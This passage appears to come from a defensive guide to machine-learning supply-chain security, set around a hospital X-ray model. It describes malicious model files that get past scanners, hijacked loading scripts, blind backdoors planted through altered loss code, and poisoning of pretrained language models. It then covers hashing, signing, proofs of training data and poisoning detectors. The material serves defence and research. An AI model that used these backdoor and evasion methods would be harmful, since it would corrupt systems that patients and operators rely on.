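These bugs were accidental, but they gave anyone who wrote a malicious file much the same power as pickle does. Even converting a file to a safer format can be risky, because the converter first has to open the original. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers X-CLIP Checkpoint Conversion Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) describes a flaw of this kind in Transformers, Hugging Face's main model library. The hospital should therefore do such conversions on an isolated machine.

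### Malicious files on model-sharing sites

Estimates of the number of dangerous files vary widely because people count different things. Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, had examined 4.47 million model versions by April 2025 and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, according to its report *4M Models Scanned* (2025). Most scanners of this kind look for features that an attacker could use, but harmless models often have them too.

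*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) counted models that did something harmful when loaded or run. Its tool, ModelShield, loads a model, gives it made-up input and records the model's requests to the operating system. Ali and Case tested 145,000 models uploaded to three sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. All 41 were on Hugging Face, where they made up about 1 in 2,600 of the models tested. Ali and Case describe only two as real-world malware, so many of the others may have been tests or demonstrations.

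One of the two was presented as a version of Qwen2, a Chinese language model. It should have had about 300 megabytes of parameters, but the file was only 10 kilobytes, which alone should have made a user suspicious. Loading it gave an outsider remote control of the computer. It was downloaded 108 times in three days, and none of the site's scanners flagged it.

Ali and Case compared ModelShield with four scanners that examine a file without running it. The table shows how the tools did on the 41 models and on Kellas and colleagues' test set.

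| Scanner | Caught, of the 41 malicious models | Missed, of 84 malicious test files | Wrongly flagged, of 252 harmless test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 5 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 82 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 2 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 (100%) | 37 | 0 |

ModelShield scored 100% on the 41 because it was the tool that found them. In the test set, it missed 37 malicious files. Of these, 23 ran but did only harmless things, such as printing a message, and most of the other 14 needed Windows or software that was missing, or contained errors that stopped them. Running a model shows only what it does on that occasion. The test also has to include using the model after it loads, because 19 of the 41 attacked only at that stage.

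The four other scanners produce many false alarms. Together they raised 565 flags on a sample of 10,000 models, and Ali and Case confirmed only 8 of the flagged models as malicious. A reviewer would have to examine about 70 flagged models to find one real attack. ModelShield caught five of the eight, so the true number of malicious models among the 145,000 is probably higher than 41.

Hugging Face scans files with PickleScan and other tools, and shows users the results. Of the 8,859 recent pickle files with a scan result in Qin and colleagues' survey, about a third were labelled "caution" and 21 were labelled "unsafe", though the survey classed all 21 as harmless. Users who see so many false warnings may start to ignore them. A clean result does not prove that a file is safe either. In December 2025, JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* disclosed three critical flaws that let malicious models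 get past PickleScan.

Newer scanners look at how a model uses a function, since the same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. Qin and colleagues' DITTO follows the pickle instructions without running the dangerous ones. It caught all 92 malicious models in their own benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) defines what a model normally needs to do while loading, training or answering, and treats everything else as suspicious. It reports no misses or false alarms across its tests, which included 77,974 models from Hugging Face.

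All of these tools look for attacks on the computer. A classifier with a hidden trigger loads and runs like any other, so even a perfect scanner of this kind would not flag it.

### Scripts that come with models and datasets

Some models use designs that the standard libraries don't yet support, so their developers supply Python code along with the parameters. The Transformers library runs this code if the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found such code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74% of the total. Some of the code defines a model's layers, and some prepares its inputs.

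Siddiq and colleagues ran several model-file scanners on these repositories. The scanners found nothing in the code that runs during loading, because they are designed to inspect the model files. General tools for checking Python code did find weaknesses, mostly minor ones such as poor error handling. But some of the code downloaded further files without checking their integrity, so a hospital that had carefully read the code could still receive different files the next time the code ran.

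A model's popularity is weak evidence that it is safe. In May 2026 someone used a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model to spread malware. The copy had almost the same description as the original, but it included a loading script that fetched a program for stealing passwords and other data from Windows machines. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy was among the site's trending repositories and showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it.

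Datasets used to carry the same risk. A dataset on Hugging Face could include a Python script that downloaded the files and arranged them into examples, and this script ran on the user's machine. Digregorio and colleagues' 2025 paper cites the discovery of several malicious dataset scripts on the site. Hugging Face first made users opt in to running these scripts. An error message quoted in the Hugging Face forum thread *HF auto train dataset load_metric error* tells users to read the script and then turn on "trust_remote_code". Few people would have read every script, and some may have turned on the setting just to clear the error. Hugging Face also stopped showing previews of datasets with scripts because "some people were abusing it", according to a reply in *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*.

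In July 2025, version 4.0.0 of Hugging Face's datasets library removed support for loading scripts. Authors must now publish their data in a standard format such as Parquet, which stores tables and contains no code. This protects users much better than a warning, because it doesn't depend on them reading code.

The change also broke some well-known datasets, including GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants. A user who reported the problem in NelsonGc's *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError* was told that nobody had yet had time to convert the dataset. Another forum thread, *Cannot load Conll2003*, suggests two ways around the error. One is to go back to version 3.6.0 or earlier, which restores the old risk. The other is to use a converted copy from a different account. The copy can't run a script, but whoever made it could have changed the data, so the hospital would need to compare it with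 the original.

### Training code that leaves the data intact

Code that runs during training can corrupt the model without touching the stored dataset. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, demonstrated this by changing how the training program calculates the loss, the penalty for wrong answers. For each example x with label y, the altered program can also make a temporary copy x* that contains the trigger, and give it the attacker's label y*. It then combines two penalties:

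loss = a × L(f(x), y) + b × L(f(x*), y*)

The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary images, and the second rewards the attacker's answer whenever the trigger appears. The attack code sets the weights a and b so that the model does well at both.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. They used it to plant backdoors in image classifiers that a single pixel could trigger, and a backdoor that switched a model to a hidden task that invaded people's privacy. The poisoned images exist only in memory while the program runs, so the dataset doesn't change. The hospital could check every hash and have a radiologist review every X-ray, and would find nothing wrong.

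The altered code is also hard to find. Developers usually check software with unit tests, which confirm that each part behaves as expected, and training with the extra term still looks normal. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) cites three popular PyTorch projects with so many loss calculations that one more would not stand out. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) considers this the backdoor attack with the most potential victims, because many people train with the same public code.

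The attackers who hijacked Ultralytics only wanted cryptocurrency, but the same access could have let them change what its users' image detectors learned. The hospital can lower the risk by keeping its own training program short and using a standard loss function, which leaves less code to review, but it still has to trust the underlying framework.

An attacker could also alter the preprocessing code, which prepares each image before it reaches the model. This code already changes every image, for example by resizing it, so it could also add a trigger to some of them and switch their labels. The files on disk would again stay the same. A sample of images and labels saved after preprocessing might reveal this if it included altered ones, but it would not reveal a change to the loss, which is computed later.

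Malicious code could leave each example and label unchanged and alter only the order in which the model trains on them. Later examples can partly undo the effect of earlier ones, as they did to Souly and colleagues' backdoor. An attacker who controls the order could try to exploit this, for instance by grouping examples so that the model learns a misleading pattern. Inspecting the dataset can't show which order the program used, because a dataset normally has no fixed order. A log of the order would help only if the attacker's code couldn't falsify it.

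After training, a compiler translates the model into instructions that run quickly on a particular chip. A malicious compiler could add a backdoor at this point. The original model would still behave correctly, and neither its parameters nor the training data would contain any trace of the backdoor. The hospital should therefore test the version it deploys, although a test that doesn't include the backdoor's trigger would still miss it.

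### A pretrained model as data that nobody can inspect

A hospital that fine-tunes a pretrained model can't inspect the data the model was originally trained on, because the examples can't be read back from its parameters. If someone poisoned that data, the parameters may contain a backdoor, and storing them in safetensors doesn't remove it because the format leaves their values unchanged. Fine-tuning on the hospital's own X-rays might weaken a backdoor, but Hu and colleagues' results show that it doesn't always remove it.

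A model may also have had several earlier owners. Kellas and colleagues found that people fine-tune well-known models such as Llama 4 and Qwen 3 and publish the results, sometimes with an added pickle file. If the hospital adapts one of these, it inherits data from the original developer and from everyone who has trained the model since, and it can't tell from the original developer's name what was added later.

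NSA recommends that developers of foundation models, the large general models that others adapt, give assurances about their data and sources and certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. It also advises customers to strongly consider requiring a formal certification and to be cautious about any model without such assurances.

The word "known" limits what a certificate can prove, because a provider can honestly sign it without having looked for poison, or after a search that missed 250 poisoned documents among billions. If the provider itself started from another company's model or used synthetic data, it also relies on those suppliers' assurances. The certificate shows that the provider accepts responsibility for a claim about its data, and a contract can give the hospital some recourse if the claim is false. It is not evidence that the model has no backdoor,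 so the model itself still has to be tested for one. A signature on the model file would show only that the hospital had received the file the provider approved.

An assurance is more useful when an outsider can check part of it. A list of datasets with their versions and download dates would let the hospital check whether any had a reported problem. A description of the filters would show whether the provider had looked for poisoning or only for poor-quality data. Commercial providers may refuse to disclose this much, in which case the hospital has to decide whether the model's better accuracy justifies the uncertainty.

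Certificates also go out of date. Suppose the provider states in March that a dataset contains no known compromised data, and researchers discover in June that it was poisoned. The statement was true when the provider made it, but it no longer helps the hospital. The contract should therefore require the provider to record which data went into each version of the model and to notify customers when a source is found to be compromised.

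## Hashes, signatures and provenance records

A contract can oblige a supplier to record which data went into a model. The hospital also needs to know that the files on its own disks match that record and that nobody has altered them since. Cryptographic checks are a very reliable way to verify this, and they take little effort for any dataset that comes as ordinary files. They cannot establish whether the files were sound to begin with.

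### Hashing and signing a dataset

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 256-bit number, normally written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing a single pixel in an image produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

The hospital starts by hashing every file and listing the names and hashes in a manifest. For the 112,000 images of ChestX-ray14, the hashes take up less than 4 megabytes. The manifest has to include the label file, because someone who wants the classifier to miss collapsed lungs could edit the labels without changing any image. It also has to tie each hash to a file name. Otherwise, an attacker could swap the names of two X-rays, and so their labels, without changing any hash on the list.

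The next step condenses the manifest into a single hash by means of a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. Take three images and a label file, and let H(a, b) mean the hash of a and b joined end to end:

h₁ = H(image 1), h₂ = H(image 2), h₃ = H(image 3), h₄ = H(labels)

left = H(h₁, h₂), right = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(left, right)

The curator then signs the root with a private key, and anyone can check this digital signature with the matching public key. Users should get the public key from somewhere other than the download page, since an attacker who can replace the data there can probably replace the key too.

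Now suppose someone adds a faint mark to the corner of image 3. Before the next training run, the hospital's program hashes the files again. h₃ has changed, so "right" and the root have changed too. The signature was made for the old root, so the check fails and training doesn't start. To find the altered file, the program compares the new tree with the stored one from the top down. Only the right half differs, and within that half only h₃ is wrong.

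A plain signed manifest would also have revealed the mark. The tree is more useful to someone who has only part of the dataset. A person holding image 3 needs only h₄ and "left" to recompute the root and confirm that the image belongs to the dataset. For a dataset of 112,000 files, this takes 17 hashes, or about 540 bytes, and the other patients' images stay private.

NSA recommends signing a dataset when an organisation takes it in and checking it again each time a training run opens the database. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the run and audit the whole database. Anyone who makes a permanent change, such as resizing or cropping an image, should add it as a new entry and sign it. The check covers the files when the program reads them, so it does not protect against a malicious library that later alters images in memory.

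NSA also wants these changes kept in an append-only log, to which people can add entries but whose old entries they can't alter unnoticed. Each entry includes the hash of the one before:

entry hash = H(previous entry hash, description of the change)

Rewriting an old entry changes every hash after it. A person with full control of the log could recalculate those hashes, so the hospital should regularly send the latest one to someone outside the department, who can then detect the change. The NSA acknowledges that organisations sometimes need to delete old material, which seems to conflict with an append-only record. The hospital can resolve most of this conflict by deleting the X-ray and keeping its hash, which doesn't reveal the image.

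### What a successful check proves

| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The hash matches the manifest | The file is identical to the one the curator hashed | Who made the manifest, and whether the file was any good |
| The signature is valid | The holder of a particular key approved this exact set of files | Whether the rightful owner was using the key, and whether anyone looked at the data |
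| The log is unbroken | People recorded these changes in this order, and nobody has rewritten them | Changes that nobody recorded, and false entries |

Hashes, signatures and provenance records cover only what happens to data after someone first records it. If the hospital's annotation firm mislabels 60 images before delivery, the hospital will hash and sign the wrong labels, and they will pass verification before every training run.

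The Australian Cyber Security Centre acknowledges this limit and says that more robust methods in development, such as lineage tracking, will show every change to a dataset since its creation. For an X-ray, the record could then start at the scanner instead of the hospital's archive, and so expose tampering between the two. A wrong label would still go undetected if the annotator entered it when the record was created, because the record would correctly name the annotator and the date.

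Hashes also help after a source turns out to be bad. The hospital can search all its datasets for the hashes of the poisoned files and find copies that arrived under another name. The search misses any copy that somebody has resized or saved in another format.

### Web datasets and harmless changes

Hashes are a direct defence against split-view poisoning for a dataset that consists of a list of web addresses. The maintainer publishes a hash of each image along with its address, and the downloader discards any image that doesn't match. The protection is complete if the maintainer hashed the images before an attacker bought any of the domains.

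A strict hash check can also discard much of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC3M files from 2018 and downloaded the images again from the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had their original hash. The other 1.8 million had changed, for example because a website had re-encoded or cropped its pictures or uploaded a sharper version. A strict check would therefore reject 62% of the available images, although the team's earlier search of the same dataset suggests that almost none of the changes were malicious.

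Checking images with a perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep most of the 1.8 million. The makers of COYO-700M published such hashes. But Carlini and colleagues point out that attackers can craft a poisoned image to match a given perceptual hash, so this check mainly detects accidental changes.

Their search for past attacks suggests a middle course, although they don't propose it as a defence. A downloader could reject changed images only from domains that have changed hands since the dataset's release. Very few of the CC3M domains they checked had both changed an image and changed hands, so this would lose far less data than rejecting every changed image. It would miss an attacker who broke into a website without buying it.

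Hashes must also be computed from the data itself, before anyone has tampered with it. The LAION-5B project released hashes of each image's address and caption, which don't detect changes to the image. A maintainer who adds hashes years after release certifies whatever the websites were serving that day, poisoned or not. Users also have to check the hashes. Two older face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, have long included hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each, only one script per dataset could verify them.

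A curator can avoid most of this trouble by distributing the actual files, as the makers of the photograph collection YFCC100M did, but this isn't practical for most web datasets. A hospital can get part of the benefit by downloading a web dataset once, inspecting it, and hashing its own copy. Later changes on the web then don't affect that copy.

### Live sites and freshly crawled pages

A hash doesn't help against frontrunning, where the official snapshot already contains the attacker's edit when Wikipedia publishes it. The remedies are meant to force the attacker to keep the edit in place for longer.

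One defence is for Wikipedia to copy its articles in random order. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If Wikipedia spread its copying randomly over 24 hours, an edit made at an arbitrary moment would be live when the article was copied in about 2.5/24, or 10%, of cases, so they say this would protect roughly 90% of articles. The estimate depends on the attacker not using a stock of fresh accounts to repeat the edit each time someone removes it.

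Holding the snapshot back for a day of review looks more effective, since editors catch most vandalism in that time. During the delay, Wikipedia would apply only corrections from trusted moderators, so that an attacker could not use the time to delete good material. Articles with little activity and languages with few moderators would remain vulnerable. No length of delay would stop edits that look fine to a human reader but affect a model.

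Freshly crawled web pages are even harder to verify because no curator has seen an approved version to compare them with. Pages also change legitimately all the time, and by any amount, so a large change isn't a warning sign. A hash of the crawler's own copy, such as the one Common Crawl keeps, can reveal later changes to that copy, but not tampering that happened before the crawl.

When there is no original to check against, Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, a test the NSA later adopted. This is an obstacle to an attacker who has bought one lapsed domain, but not to a network of connected sites like Pravda. The test also discards anything that appears only once, including most specialist knowledge. It would be useless for X-rays, because a genuine scan normally has one source, and finding it on several sites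 would show only that it had been copied.

As a fallback, the NSA advises organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data thoroughly not to use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. A hospital could easily follow this advice, but few developers of large language models could, because so much of their text comes from crawls.

### Tools for signing and describing data and models

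Signing used to require developers to protect a private key for years, and many open-source projects didn't do it. Sigstore, a free service backed by the Linux Foundation, removes most of that work. A developer, or an automated release job, logs in with an existing identity such as a GitHub account. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the identity to a new key and expires within minutes. The developer signs the file, Sigstore records the signature in a public append-only log, and the developer discards the key. Users then check that the signature came from the identity they expected. PyPI has accepted signed records of this kind since late 2024.

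The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a model-signing tool based on the same ideas in 2025. It hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with Sigstore or a conventional key. Swapping the parameters, the settings or a loading script therefore breaks the signature. NVIDIA adopted the tool early for the models in its own catalogue. A dataset is also a folder of files, so a hospital could protect its X-rays in the same way.

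SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, covers how software is built. A build service produces a provenance record listing the source code it used, the instructions it followed and the hash of the result. The first level requires only that this record exists. The second requires a hosted service to sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate each build, so that a malicious build job can't reach the signing key and forge its own record. A user can then require that a library came from the project's official repository rather than somebody's laptop.

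Content credentials attach signed metadata to photographs, video and other media, describing who made a file, with what, and how it has been edited. The NSA recommends them for tracking the origin of data, but quotes the caveat that they don't establish whether the content is "true". Most existing images have no credentials, and many websites strip metadata when they process an upload. Credentials therefore suit news photographs better than web-scale training sets, and a missing one is no reason for suspicion.

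Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons introduced in 2024, is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. A Croissant file lists the dataset's files, their structure and their licence, and can include a SHA-256 hash for each file. Hugging Face and Kaggle, two of the main sites for sharing datasets, generate these descriptions automatically, so adoption has been easy. But the content comes largely from the uploader, and the format doesn't require a signature. An attacker who can edit both the data and its description can change the description to match the altered data, so the hospital should include the Croissant file in its own signed manifest.

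### When attackers control the signing pipeline

A signature is only as trustworthy as the process that produces it. In the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM, the project's official pipeline built and signed the malicious release, according to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) and the maintainers' account. The signature would have been valid, so checking it would have made a user more confident about installing the malware.

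A provenance record might not have helped much either. According to Wang, the attacker changed the genuine release repository to point to malicious source code stored elsewhere. The record would correctly have named the genuine repository as the place where the build ran. The malicious source would have appeared only in the list of what the build job downloaded. SLSA doesn't require that list to be complete, and a user would have had to read it to notice the malicious source.

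Signatures could have helped in the March attack, which bypassed the pipeline. If LiteLLM had already been attaching signed provenance to its releases, a user who required it would have rejected both malicious versions. Signatures thus force an attacker to take over the build process, which is harder than stealing one password. A public log of signatures also makes the clean-up easier, because maintainers can list everything signed in their name during an attack and may notice a release that none of them made.

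A stronger check is for someone independent to rebuild the software from the public source and compare hashes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends these reproducible builds for models too. The developer publishes the components and instructions, and the user produces the same model and confirms it with a checksum. This can work for packaging a finished model, but it rarely works for training one. Small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic give two runs on the same data slightly different parameters, and a single different digit changes the hash completely.

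### Proving which data went into a model

The hospital may therefore have a signed dataset and a signed model, but only the provider's word that one was used to train the other. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, aim to provide evidence of this link through a "proof of training data", a procedure by which a trainer convinces a verifier that a given dataset produced a given model.

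The verifier receives a transcript of the training run, which contains the data, the training code and settings, and a series of checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training). Choi and colleagues use tests that need less computation than repeating the whole run. A regulator who repeated the run for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers together.

The first stops a trainer from inventing a convenient dataset afterwards. Before training, the trainer hashes every example and combines the hashes, along with a random number r, into a seed:

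s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

The seed determines the model's random starting parameters and the order of the examples. Altering one example changes the seed and therefore the order, which would no longer match the checkpoints.

The second test relies on a habit of language models. Just after training on a passage, a model predicts it unusually well, and the advantage then fades. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the verifier calculates:

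memorisation = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

If the trainer is honest, this value should peak at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. If the trainer skipped the example or made up the checkpoint, the peak is missing. The verifier can use a sample of 1% of the data, in which case the new tests add about 1.3% to the computation of the original run. If a segment looks wrong, the verifier retrains it from one checkpoint to the next and checks whether the result is close to the reported one. This retraining takes additional computation.

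Choi and colleagues tried the tests on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, using 8.8 billion tokens and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They caught transcripts spliced together from two runs and transcripts with artificial checkpoints in the middle. They could also tell when a trainer had skipped as little as 5% of a segment's examples.

Secret additions were much harder to detect. The verifier can't test for memorisation of a passage it has never seen, so the test found nothing when the researchers added undeclared text to a segment. The addition did cause an unusually large change in the parameters, and retraining confirmed it, but the added text made up 5% or 50% of the segment in these trials. Choi and colleagues say that their method doesn't catch small additions and so can't "spot inserted backdoors". Small additions matter most to a defender worried about 250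 poisoned documents. The verifier must also have suitable hardware and be trusted with the trainer's data and parameters, which a commercial developer might refuse to hand over.

### A record made during training

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, detect undeclared additions to the training data by recording the run as it happens. At each parameter update, their software stores a hash of the data batch and compact fingerprints of the model before and after the update. These records form a signed chain like the append-only log above. The software also replays a random 1% of the updates to check that the declared batch produces the recorded change. If the trainer added an undeclared document to a replayed batch, the result won't match the record, which reveals the addition.

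If each update has an independent 1% chance of replay, the chance of catching at least one of k dishonest updates is:

P = 1 − 0.99ᵏ

With 250 poisoned documents in 250 separate updates, the chance of discovery is 92%. A trainer who packed them into ten updates would face only a 10% chance, though Souly and colleagues found that packing poison into few batches makes it less effective. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection at the amounts of poison that earlier research found effective, and better detection of additions than Choi and colleagues' method. Their system made training a model with 2 billion parameters take up to 1.19 times as long, so a ten-day run could take nearly twelve days. They have not tested it on a larger model.

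A verifier can use a finished record to check whether a particular example was in the training data and, with access to the data, whether one was left out. If a dataset turned out to be poisoned months later, customers could check the record to see whether their model had used it, rather than rely on the provider's memory.

The guarantee has a practical weakness because the trainer controls the computer that makes the record. The software therefore keeps the signing secrets in a deliberately obscured component, which Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't copy or imitate. They describe this as an engineering trade-off for speed, and their formal proofs rely on a stronger but slower form of protection.

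Both methods also address dishonest trainers rather than dishonest suppliers. If an honest developer unknowingly downloads 250 poisoned documents and declares them with the rest of the training data, every replay matches and the record is valid.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Trainers who don't want to reveal their data or parameters might use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. They first publish a commitment, a value similar to a hash that binds them to specific data or a specific model without revealing either. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes three things these proofs can show: that a committed model produced a particular answer, that each training step used the committed data and parameters, or that the training or the finished model has a particular property.

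Proving every training step would be the most useful option for data integrity, but it takes by far the most computing time. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an old and fairly small image classifier. At that rate, it would take about six months to prove a run of 18,000 steps, the length of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment.

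Liang and colleagues avoid the computational burden by proving only how the finished model performs. The trainer commits to the parameters, the auditor then chooses test passages, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them. Because the model is fixed first, the trainer can't tune it to the test. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. The proof doesn't depend on the training data, so it can't show where the model's behaviour came from. A model with a backdoor would pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger. An auditor who suspects a particular document can ask for the model's loss on it, since a very low loss suggests that the model has memorised the text.

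Even a proof of every training step depends on the dataset the trainer committed to. Like earlier work on proofs of training, *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that the committed dataset is authentic and treats forged datasets as out of scope. *ZKPROV* (2025) notes that proving a model followed the correct training procedure doesn't prove that it was trained on an authorised dataset.

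*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) tries to supply that link for fine-tuning, where only a small add-on to the model changes and proofs take less computation. The trainer commits to the data and to a policy on which examples are allowed and in what amounts. The proof fails if the trainer adds an example that isn't allowed, skips or reorders updates, changes the settings or exceeds a quota. It also keeps the examples hidden. A hospital could use this to hold a contractor to an approved set of X-rays without giving every auditor access to patients' images. Since the auditor never sees the images, someone has to check them for poison before they go on the approved list.

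## Finding poisoned examples by inspecting the data

Checking whether a training example, such as an X-ray, was already poisoned when it arrived requires examining its content. Most datasets are too large for people to examine by eye, so programs do most of the checking, usually by looking for examples that differ from the rest. This works when the poisoned examples are unusual in a way that the program measures.

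### Simple checks

The cheapest checks need little more than a short script, and some of them need a second person.

| Check | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Format: every file opens and has the expected type, size and fields | Corrupted files, error pages saved as images | Poison in a valid file |
| Value ranges | A patient aged 400, a measurement in the wrong unit | Changes within the normal range |
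| Label agreement: a second person labels a random sample | Careless or dishonest labelling | Clean-label poison, and wrong labels too rare to reach the sample |
| Duplicates and near-duplicates | One example repeated to give it more weight | Poison that the attacker words differently each time |
| Comparison by source: label rates and averages for each supplier and delivery | A supplier whose data suddenly changes | Poison spread thinly over many suppliers |

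Some arithmetic shows how much relabelling is worthwhile. If an annotator has mislabelled 60 of the hospital's 6,000 X-rays, the chance that a random sample of n images contains at least one of them is roughly:

P = 1 − (1 − n/6,000)⁶⁰

A sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one of the 60 wrong labels, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Even the larger sample would contain only about three of them, so after finding one the hospital should recheck everything the same annotator labelled.

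Comparing sources does not require a second labeller. Suppose the annotation firm divides the 6,000 images at random among 20 people, and a fifth of the images show a collapsed lung. Each person should report about 60 cases in 300 images, and the number would seldom fall outside the range of 46 to 74 by chance. An annotator who marked every collapsed lung as healthy would report none, but one who mislabelled only the five that carry a particular clinic's mark would report about 55, which is within the normal range.

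These checks mostly catch accidents. Accidents are common enough to justify the effort, and the same checks will stop a careless attacker.

### Quality filters

Developers of language models already filter training data to improve the model, but a poisoned document that reads well can pass these filters. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted passed almost as often as real ones.

Image datasets have similar filters, and *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes the main ones. The makers of LAION scored each image with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a caption, and dropped poor matches. DataComp, a benchmark for comparing such filters, also includes filters for a picture's appearance and watermarks. None of these filters measures whether an example would teach a model something harmful.

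In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested caption matching as a poison detector against 19 attacks on models that handle images and text. It found more than 90% of the poison in six attacks and less than 10% in ten. It also flagged about 5% of clean examples, so in those ten attacks it did little better than random selection. Caption matching works when the attacker pairs a picture with the wrong words but fails when the pair makes sense because, as Li and colleagues note, a good-quality example can still have a malicious influence on training.

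Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, has similar limits. *BhashaGuard* (Layek, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used several language models to remove Hindi product reviews with suspicious perplexity from a classifier's training data. It tested one backdoor triggered by an uncommon word and another triggered by a natural sentence, "I bought last week". The filter cut the two attacks' average success rates by 46.4% and 44.1%, so much of the poison still took effect.

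### Outlier removal

The oldest methods meant for attackers remove outliers, the examples that lie far from others with the same label. In its simplest form, outlier removal works as follows:

1. Describe each example as a list of numbers, x, such as the number of times each word occurs in an email.
2. For each label y, calculate the average of its examples, μ.
3. Give each example a score equal to its distance from that average, s = ‖x − μ‖.
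4. Discard the examples with the highest scores, for instance the top 5% for each label, and train on the rest.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) compares this score with four others. The first measures distance only along the line between the average examples of the two labels. The second is the example's loss under a model trained on all the data, because poisoned examples are expected to be hard to fit. The third measures how much of an example falls outside the main patterns of variation in the dataset. The fourth is the distance to the example's fifth-nearest neighbour, which is large for an isolated point.

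All of these methods assume that poison lies far from clean data, as *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out. They also have to calculate what is normal from data that may include the poison. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) warns that an attacker can use this to shift the filter. If 3% of the examples with a label are poisoned and all sit 10 units from the clean average in the same direction, they move the measured average 0.3 units in that direction. A defender with a small trusted sample can avoid this by calculating the average from that sample alone.

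Measuring the distance between raw pixels is a poor way to find poisoned images. Two healthy X-rays can differ in thousands of pixels because one patient is larger, while a trigger may change only a few. The two best-known methods for finding backdoors therefore compare a trained network's representations of the images.

### Activation clustering

A neural network converts an image into a series of lists of numbers, called activations. The last list before the answer summarises the features the network uses to choose its answer. If someone has planted a backdoor, the network labels both a healthy X-ray and a marked X-ray of a collapsed lung "healthy", but for different reasons, so their activations should differ.

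Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. For each label, compress the activations to about ten numbers per example and split the examples into two groups with k-means, a standard method that puts each example in the group whose average is nearer.
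4. Decide whether one of the groups is poison.
5. Remove that group, or correct its labels, and retrain.

Step 4 is necessary because k-means always produces two groups, even from clean data. One test compares their sizes. Clean labels split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while poisoned labels split into a large group and a small one. Another test measures how distinct the groups are. Chen and colleagues got the best results by training a new network without the suspect group and then using it to classify that group. The new network gives most clean examples their original label, but it would classify marked X-rays of collapsed lungs as "collapsed lung".

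The method also makes human review practical, because a person can examine a group of images together instead of thousands one by one. A mosaic of one group in a traffic-sign dataset showed stop signs with a sticker, all labelled as speed limits. A radiologist could check a mosaic of X-rays in the same way.

In tests on handwritten digits with 10% of each label poisoned, activation clustering separated the poisoned examples with an F1 score of 99.96%, compared with 15.8% for clustering the raw pixels. The results on traffic signs and film reviews were perfect. However, these conditions were favourable because the poison made up between 10% and 33% of a label. If 4,800 of the hospital's images are labelled "healthy", 250 poisoned ones would make up only about 5% of that label.

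This defence assumes that poisoned examples form a separate, smaller group in the network's internal representations. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clean and poisoned images do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the same kind of internal description, which they call a representation, but look for a direction instead of a group. A trigger is a strong clue to the label, so training tends to amplify it. The poisoned examples should therefore all be displaced from the average in a similar direction. The algorithm has five steps:

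1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the representation R(xᵢ) of each example with a given label.
2. Calculate the average representation, R̄, and subtract it from each one. This is called centring.
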